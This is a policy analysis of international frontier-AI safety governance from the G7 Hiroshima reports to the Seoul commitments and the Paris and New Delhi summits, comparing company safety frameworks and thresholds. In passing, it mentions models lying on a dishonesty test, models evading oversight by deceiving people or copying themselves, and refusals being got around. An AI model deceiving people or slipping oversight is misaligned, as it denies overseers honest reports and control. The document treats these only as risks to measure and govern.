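The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat then checks that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but "will not assess or verify the substance". Organisations that report appear under a "HAIP Brand", short for Hiroshima AI Process, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

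The OECD may remove an organisation from this list if it goes more than a year without reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its own answers. Neither Bletchley text included such a penalty. But the reporting rules make nobody responsible for detecting false answers, and a developer can avoid the penalty by never reporting.

### Who reports and who does not

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round of April 2025, and six more followed by the end of that year. On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 answers to version 2.0, and it added four in November. The list in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* shows which of the leading model developers took part:

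| Developer | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
| Microsoft | Reported | Reported |
| Google | Reported | Apparently reported |
| Amazon | Reported | Pledged to report, but has not |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | Pledged to report, but has not |
| Meta | No report | No report |
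| xAI | No report | No report |

The pledges come from a list of more than 50 organisations that the OECD (2026) published at the launch. The OECD encouraged them to report by 1 September but set no final deadline, so Amazon and Mistral AI are late but not in breach. Anthropic reported although it was not on the list.

No Chinese developer has reported, and probably none is eligible to. Organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI.

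The rise from 19 to 31 reports therefore shows little about frontier AI. Nine of the 31 came from French organisations, compared with none in 2025, probably because France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. One of the nine was RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Another report came from a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD had designed version 2.0 to attract smaller organisations and can reasonably call this a success, but Cohere was the only leading model developer to join.

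### Two answers to the same question

The first question in the 2025 version was how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI answered in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that a model scoring "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it, and that one scoring "Critical" needs them before development continues. It then sorted risks into those that are acceptable, those that need mitigation and those that are unacceptable, and listed eight areas that get particular attention.

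The answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is one sentence directing the reader to a section of the company's online Transparency Hub.

The companies' answers on testing differ in the same way. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had looked for flaws in GPT-4o before its launch, and it named the American and British institutes among its partners. Anthropic again gave a link, though it answered a few questions directly. For example, it reported that it trains all its staff in security and has signed an agreement with other frontier developers to share information about threats.

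None of this shows that Anthropic tested less or thought less about risk, since the details may well have been on the pages it linked to. But readers have to look outside the framework to compare the two companies, and Anthropic can rewrite those pages at any time, so the report is not a reliable record of what the company was doing in April 2025. OpenAI's answer is more informative, though it does not explain when safeguards are "sufficient". Both companies answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports to identify risks, which makes their answers easy to compare but tells the reader almost nothing about what either company does.

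*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports published by late November 2025 and draws on 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third of them relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations seldom separated what they already did from what they planned. Many described red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether it worked.

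Most importantly for frontier AI, large developers under public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, though they could have disclosed the most. Bogen and colleagues see this as an incentive problem. A company with good practices gains little from reporting if outsiders cannot tell those practices from mediocre ones, and a company with poor practices does not want to make comparison easier. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring or ranking the reports, they met objections.

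The OECD (2025) was more positive about the first round, concluding in a press release on its own analysis that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" for evaluating and reducing risks. That may be true, but the evidence is the organisations' own reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, instead emphasised the "wide variance" that the same analysis revealed, and blamed it partly on the unstructured questionnaire.

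There is still a reasonable case for the framework. Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report can help a company see gaps in its policies and settle who is responsible for what, and that business customers can use the reports when choosing a supplier. They recommended more structured questions, separate guidance for different kinds of company, and disclosure of whether anyone had audited the answers. Version 2.0 partly addresses the first two. Tick-boxes will make reports easier to compare, though a tick beside "independent third-party red teaming" could mean two days' work by one contractor or three months by a specialist team.

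The code and the reporting framework answer the six questions rather differently:

| Question | Code of conduct | Reporting framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Organisations developing advanced AI; governments on monitoring | Any eligible organisation that volunteers |
| What must they do? | Eleven actions, including testing, securing weights and publishing results | Answer every question and attest that the answers are accurate |
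| By when? | Before and after release, with no dates | At least every 12 months |
| To what standard? | "Commensurate to the risks" | Complete answers and working links |
| Who checks? | No answer at first; governments promised to propose tools | The OECD checks completeness, not truth |
| What follows if they fail? | No answer | Possible removal from the OECD's list |

Because the framework sets precise reporting requirements while the code describes safety measures only vaguely, a developer could meet every checkable requirement by reporting a weak testing programme honestly and on time. That report would still be useful to customers and regulators, who could not learn about the developer's testing from the code alone.

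### Evian and the "trusted partners"

By the time the G7 leaders met in Evian, France, in June 2026, the members other than the United States were at least as worried about losing access to frontier models as about the models' safety. Days earlier, an American order had led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from customers everywhere. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

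The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies joined the G7 leaders for a working session on the last day. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, describes this as a first for the G7 and says they discussed access to frontier models and threats to national security. Reports soon followed of a "trusted partner" programme, a US-led coalition on AI, which was the focus of iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. French president Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks on wider access to leading American models.

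The scheme does not appear in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), published on 17 June. The statement's only paragraph on frontier AI gives tasks only to officials. Finance ministers and central bank governors are to "further discuss" opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. A group of cyber experts is to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate". The leaders also encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more to existing G7 groups. They set no deadlines and asked nothing of developers beyond taking part in discussions.

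Access affects safety, because a government that cannot use a model will struggle to test it or prepare its hospitals for what the model can do. But a list of trusted partners would determine who may use American models, and a country could be on it without anyone having promised to make those models safer.

### A high-level group as an option

The G7's digital ministers discussed AI safety again on 20 October 2026, in an online meeting that France chaired. Japan's communications ministry published a provisional translation of the chair's statement, which the Japanese editor Akinai Kanehiro summarises in 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The ministers discussed cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over a model. Their May declaration had referred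 more generally to "design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities".

The ministers discussed measures that companies could take at every stage, including before release. This is weaker than the 2023 code, in which the governments called on companies to act. The ministers also agreed that G7 members need a coordinated approach to understanding risks and incidents and sharing information about them. They wanted to build on existing work, including the network of AI safety institutes and the Hiroshima reports, with developers cooperating voluntarily. As Akinai points out, this avoids a struggle over who would design and lead a new institution. It also means that the G7 would rely partly on reports whose substance nobody has checked.

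The chair's statement also raised the possibility of a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work, including in fast-moving, serious situations. This was one of several options the ministers had been able to consider, but they did not create the group or set a starting date.

There is a practical case for such a group. The G7 already has four channels that deal with parts of the problem: a digital working group, a cybersecurity working group, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and financial supervisors, and a cyber group that reports to foreign ministries. If criminals used a frontier model against hospitals and banks in several G7 countries at once, all four would have reason to meet, but none would clearly be in charge.

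## Seoul, May 2024: companies promise safety frameworks and limits on risk

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies promised to state in advance how much risk would be too much. Neither the Bletchley texts nor the G7 code contained such a request. Nine of the companies were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China.

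Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025) reported that they were the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, had not signed.

### The eight commitments

The companies gave themselves one firm deadline. According to the archived copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it measures severe risks from its models and what it does when those risks grow. The companies also agreed to eight numbered commitments:

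1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close each model is to them.
3. Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for the weights of unreleased models.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
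5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this, and take new science and standards into account.
6. Keep to the first five commitments, and give named people inside the company the job and the resources.
7. Tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, unless the harm to safety or to commercial secrets would outweigh the benefit, and share more detail with trusted parties.
8. Explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the framework, "if at all".

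The thresholds and the promise to stop are the most important commitments. In the hospital example, a developer might set its threshold at a model that can break into a typical hospital network without expert help. If a new model could do that, the developer would have to add safeguards until criminals could no longer use it this way. If no safeguard worked, the developer would have to withhold the model or stop building it. The companies also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and make it possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The G7 governments had not asked for any of this when they wrote of "unreasonable risks".

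The companies qualified all eight commitments in the introduction. Because the science is changing, their approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. This is sensible when a test has gone out of date, but the companies did not say whether it also applies to their promise to stop.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the commitments, companies should consider their home governments' test results, take those governments' advice on thresholds, and give them more detailed information than the public gets. Each of these applies only "as appropriate", and the companies decide what is appropriate. The governments at Seoul separately promised to work on shared thresholds of their own.

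OpenAI might therefore ask its home government, the United States, where to set its limit on hacking risk. It has no particular duty to ask the Kenyan government, although a Kenyan hospital is no safer than an American one from a model that can hack.

Each company decides how much risk is too much, whether its model has reached that point and whether its safeguards are good enough. Top executives usually make these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision, which can include "accepting any residual risks". At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their justification relies heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose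 the board.

Companies have used this freedom in odd ways. xAI, for example, will deploy a system if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Both limits are quoted in a comparison of company frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The limits are precise, but it is far from obvious that a model that lies in 49% of cases is honest enough, and a government might well have chosen a different number.

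There was a fair case for letting companies go first, since they knew their models best and the British institute was only six months old in May 2024. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, also supported the commitments in that press release, but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. When a reporter asked whether voluntary promises were enough, a British government spokesperson answered that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

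| Question | Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each company; home governments advise if the company finds it appropriate |
| What must they do? | Assess risks, set thresholds, publish a framework, add safeguards, stop if these are not enough |
| By when? | Framework by February 2025; risk assessment before deployment; no other dates |
| To what standard? | Thresholds that each company sets for itself |
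| Who checks? | The company, which must explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" |
| What follows if they fail? | A company must stop if it cannot keep risk below its threshold; no answer if it breaks its promise |

### Who met the deadline

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by March 2025, the month after the deadline, according to an earlier edition of METR's comparison. METR listed the same twelve in December 2025. All but Magic and Nvidia were original signatories. xAI had met the deadline only with a draft and did not publish a finished framework until August 2025.

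Eight signatories had still not published a full framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarised its existing rules for governing AI but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its own devices. At least two of the six, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no full framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline.

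Every signatory promised to publish a framework, whatever its models could do. A company whose models are well behind might say that it has nothing to assess, because the commitments apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That might excuse it from testing, but it could still have published a framework stating at what point it would become concerned.

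The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter test and reported in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise. It counted Meta and xAI among those that fell short, although both had published something. Its test is closer to what the companies signed, since they had promised a document with specific contents.

### What the twelve frameworks contain

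METR read the twelve frameworks and recorded which of nine common elements each contained. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. They differ on the rest:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
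| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Tests that draw out a model's full abilities are important because a model trained to refuse harmful requests can look harmless until somebody finds a way around the refusals. To find out what criminals could eventually get from its model, a developer has to test a version that does not refuse.

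By the end of 2025, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had frameworks with the main elements that all the signatories had promised, namely thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development. These six companies made up less than a third of the signatories. Cohere published its framework on time, but it contained none of these elements.

Even this may be generous, because METR recorded whether an element was present but not how strong it was. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. Nvidia wrote only of having "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR counted both as conditions for halting development, though Nvidia did not specify when a pause would be necessary.

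### One danger, two thresholds

All nine frameworks with thresholds cover help with biological weapons, so this is a good place to see how differently companies draw the line. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force in its present version, 3.4, since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates in its second version from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Each company has a lower and a higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons:

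| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain weapons, and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
| What the company then does | Keeps its current protections or better ones | Does not deploy until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
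| Higher threshold | With the model, a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| What the company then does | Applies equally strong protections to more uses, and advises policymakers on the likeliest threats | Requires safeguards during development, and halts development until it has specified them |

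If a model could help a chemistry graduate make a known poison capable of killing a few dozen people, it would probably cross OpenAI's lower threshold, which covers known threats. It might not cross Anthropic's lower threshold, because a few dozen deaths may not be catastrophic in Anthropic's sense. If a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a known, regulated pathogen on its own, OpenAI would have to treat it as having crossed the higher threshold. The same model might cross only Anthropic's lower threshold, because Anthropic's higher one concerns new weapons.

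The two companies could therefore get the same test results for the same model and treat it differently without either breaking its Seoul promises. OpenAI's thresholds look stricter in these two cases, but much depends on how each company interprets words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI's lower threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices or all of them.

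When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that its preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests is weak evidence that a model would help somebody build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave an ambiguous result, and by the time such studies finish, there are more powerful models. The company applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution.

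Companies can also change their thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic's higher threshold concerned substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic has since replaced it with the threshold about scarce specialists, whose wording it revised again in May 2026 to match the threat it had in mind more closely. The change may well be an improvement, and Anthropic recorded it in a public changelog, as the Seoul text requires, but no government had to agree to it.

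### How outsiders have graded the companies

The most recent broad assessment is the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute averaged the experts' grades, and Anthropic came first overall with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

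On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, Z.ai a D- and Mistral AI an F. The reviewers found that frameworks had become fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. They recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' consent. They considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because they found no procedure linking a breach to the decision to deploy, although METR had counted those thresholds as conditions for halting deployment.

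These grades are expert opinions, and the reviewers were free to decide how to weight the evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies completed the survey. xAI and Mistral AI were among those that did not, so they could have missed credit for practices they had never made public.

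Mistral AI replied that the index penalises open models like its own. Anyone can download these, so the businesses that use them can add the safety controls they need. The company also objected to a handful of firms deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. That is a reasonable criticism of the Seoul commitments, which leave this decision to each firm, but it does not explain why Mistral AI has not published the framework it promised. Thresholds are arguably more important for an open model, because a criminal who downloads one can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take it back.

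In an older set of promises, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing before release and protecting model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these down into a detailed scoring scheme and used it to score what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

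A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. Some companies with a zero may secure their weights well but prefer not to describe how. As with the Hiroshima reports, outsiders cannot tell which ones do. The researchers recommended that companies making commitments disclose how they meet each one, and that someone verify the disclosures.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

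The best-known accusation that a company broke its Seoul promises is against Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until 16 April. A model card is a short document on what a model can do and how the company tested it. Google explained the delay by calling the March release "experimental", and said it had already tested the model for safety. When the card was published, outside experts complained that it contained very little about dangerous capabilities.

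In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the commitments. Google told TIME magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that outside testers had examined the model. One tester was the UK's AI Security Institute, which Google confirmed had received the model only after the March release.

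The purpose of the commitments supported the parliamentarians' case better than the wording did. The signatories had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, and a report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a new model. Calling the release experimental was a weak excuse, because the public could already use it. But the companies had set no deadline for these reports and had promised to consider outside tests only "as appropriate". They did have to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so. Requiring the report on the day of release would have settled the argument.

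### What became of the promise to stop

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said the companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The companies would dispute that description, and some have moved further from their pledges than others.

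Anthropic made the clearest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But it now only recommends that the industry have security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights, and does not promise to provide that security unilaterally.

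The company gave several reasons. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful developer stops while others continue, it will lose its ability to do safety research and the least careful will set the pace. The ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competition and growth. No company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone, because meeting the highest standard would probably require help from national security agencies.

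Anthropic retains a narrower promise to delay, mainly for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. It does not promise to delay when competitors are close and lack strong safety measures, though it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations.

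Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision, but came to think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not keep.

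They still had serious concerns. Breaking a pledge to pause would have brought Anthropic heavy public criticism, and pausing might have persuaded governments that the danger was real. A report that admits high risk and then justifies deployment will have neither effect. Other companies had copied Anthropic's framework and might now copy its retreat.

Many outsiders felt misled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think Anthropic was committing to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for this impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times. The footnote is a decent legal defence, but Anthropic let people rely on the headline commitment and has little reason to complain that they did.

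In place of its earlier promise, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and the riskier ones it uses internally. In each report, it must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes safety goals and reports on whether it has met them. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that meets the very high bar for automated research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. An outside party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. The public can now learn more about what Anthropic is doing, but Anthropic still decides whether the benefits justify the risks.

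The revision is hard to reconcile with the fourth Seoul commitment, which makes no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic's best defence is the sentence that lets companies' approaches evolve if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did. That sentence covers all eight commitments, including the promise to stop. On that reading, though, any signatory could cancel its promise to stop by publishing an explanation.

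OpenAI had added an exception tied to competitors' releases ten months earlier. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported in April 2025 that the company might change its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. The exception is narrower than Anthropic's revision, but it also makes one company's limits depend on another's conduct.

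Google DeepMind's 2025 framework allows the company to judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, so a general decline in security would lower the standard. In April 2026, however, the company added capability levels that trigger assessment before a model becomes critically dangerous. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

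In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, one level above where it had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. At the Critical level, its framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The announcement did not establish that the model had reached that level, and OpenAI decides both whether it has and when the safeguards are adequate. Still, the announcement gave governments and security teams a warning they might not have had without a published threshold.

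As a remedy, Anthropic proposes that companies, including itself, should no longer make such decisions. Its current policy says that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. If governments do this through national laws, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence, so that developers do not benefit from working under the weakest.

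## What governments promised at Seoul, and what Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026 kept of it

At Seoul, companies promised to set their own limits, while governments promised to work on shared limits. The governments' promises are in two texts, both included in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration. The same ten countries had backed the Safety Testing statement at Bletchley. The leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, which governments had called "particularly strong" six months earlier, and noted the companies' new commitments. Otherwise they mostly supported existing work, such as the Hiroshima code and the AI safety institutes, and set themselves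 no deadlines.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the more ambitious Seoul Ministerial Statement. The countries included the United States, the United Kingdom and France, as well as India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines. China joined the discussions but did not sign.

### The promise of shared thresholds

The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They stated an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025, less than nine months later.

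This is a cautious promise. A government can plan to collaborate and never finish, and it can fall short of an ambition without breaking its word. Even a finished proposal would only have been something to consider. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, was firmer, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds".

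The ministers were more specific about what could make a risk severe. Their two examples were a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, and a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also listed factors for judging a model, including its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and how many people it reaches. They did not mention hacking, so it is unclear whether they would have considered the model in the hospital example a severe risk.

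Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, explained that under the two promises, companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set thresholds at which risks become severe. The countries' thresholds would have shown when a model needed safeguards, but the ministers did not specify who would have to act once a model crossed one. OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds for biological weapons, and a shared threshold would still have given outsiders a common standard for comparing them.

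The ministers also recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage frontier risks in their own countries, and accepted the role in outside evaluations that a smaller group had recognised at Bletchley. Their role in setting up frameworks covers only "commercially or publicly available" models, which excludes models a developer uses only internally. The promise about thresholds has no such restriction.

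| Question | The ministers' promise on thresholds |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | 27 governments and the EU, with companies, academics and civil society; nobody in the lead |
| What must they do? | Identify thresholds, define dangerous capabilities and develop proposals |
| By when? | Before the Paris summit of February 2025 |
| To what standard? | Risks that would be "severe" without safeguards, with two examples |
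| Who checks? | No answer |
| What follows if they fail? | No answer |

The deadline is the best part of the promise, because it lets a reader see whether the governments met it.

### What was ready by the deadline

The OECD did much of the preparation. It held a public consultation in 2024. In *Seeking your views*, it asked whether thresholds should depend on the computing power that goes into a model, how to measure real systems against a threshold, and what requirements should apply to a system that exceeds one. It also surveyed 166 experts. Researchers presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group in November, according to the OECD (2025).

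According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the British institute and the OECD then brought experts together at the Paris summit to discuss what thresholds could do. The programme for a panel on 7 February, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cited the ministers' ambition but still treated the usefulness of thresholds as an open question. The full survey report, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), came out in August, six months after the deadline. According to the report, it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

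The governments got a consultation, a survey and a discussion, but there is no sign that the 27 countries put a joint proposal to the Paris summit. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* suggested that they use the summit to agree that international thresholds were necessary and to establish interim ones, which would have been well short of a finished standard.

The ministers had also wanted the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety before Paris, and it appeared in January 2025. The proposals may have turned out differently simply because nobody in particular had the job of writing them, while a group of scientists was responsible for the report.

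### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the British defence think tank RUSI treats this as an unexpected turn. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the summit statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with the list of signatories. The signatories included China and 21 of the 27 countries whose ministers had made the promise about thresholds.

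The Paris signatories wanted to widen access to AI, avoid concentrated markets, protect working conditions and limit AI's environmental impact. They announced a platform for AI in the public interest and welcomed an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, on AI's energy use. On frontier safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risks they promised to "keep addressing" were those to information integrity. They gave developers no responsibility and did not mention thresholds, although work on them was unfinished.

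Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted 14 references to safety in the Seoul Declaration and six in the Paris statement. One of the six is the name of the Bletchley summit.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Besides its complaint about national security, the UK said the statement lacked clarity on global governance. Singh and colleagues infer the American position from Vice President JD Vance's summit speech, in which he wanted more attention to AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could impede innovation.

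The British objection is partly justified, since the statement does not mention attacks on hospitals or power stations. A note on Digital Watch's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the text to civil uses of AI. That limit can't explain the omission, because earlier summits had worked within it too, and a criminal using a commercial model is not a military matter. Still, the objection is hard to take entirely at face value, because a year later the UK endorsed a New Delhi text that was no clearer about global governance and did little more than call security important.

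### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted the declaration. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 names, and later counts are slightly higher. The United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom all endorsed the declaration. According to the embassy's list, so did every country behind the Seoul promise except Nigeria and Türkiye.

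The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety", "risk", "frontier" or "threshold". In the passage closest to the subject, the endorsers recognised "the importance of security in AI systems", along with "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. The summit's working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed a very similar collection called the AI Safety Commons.

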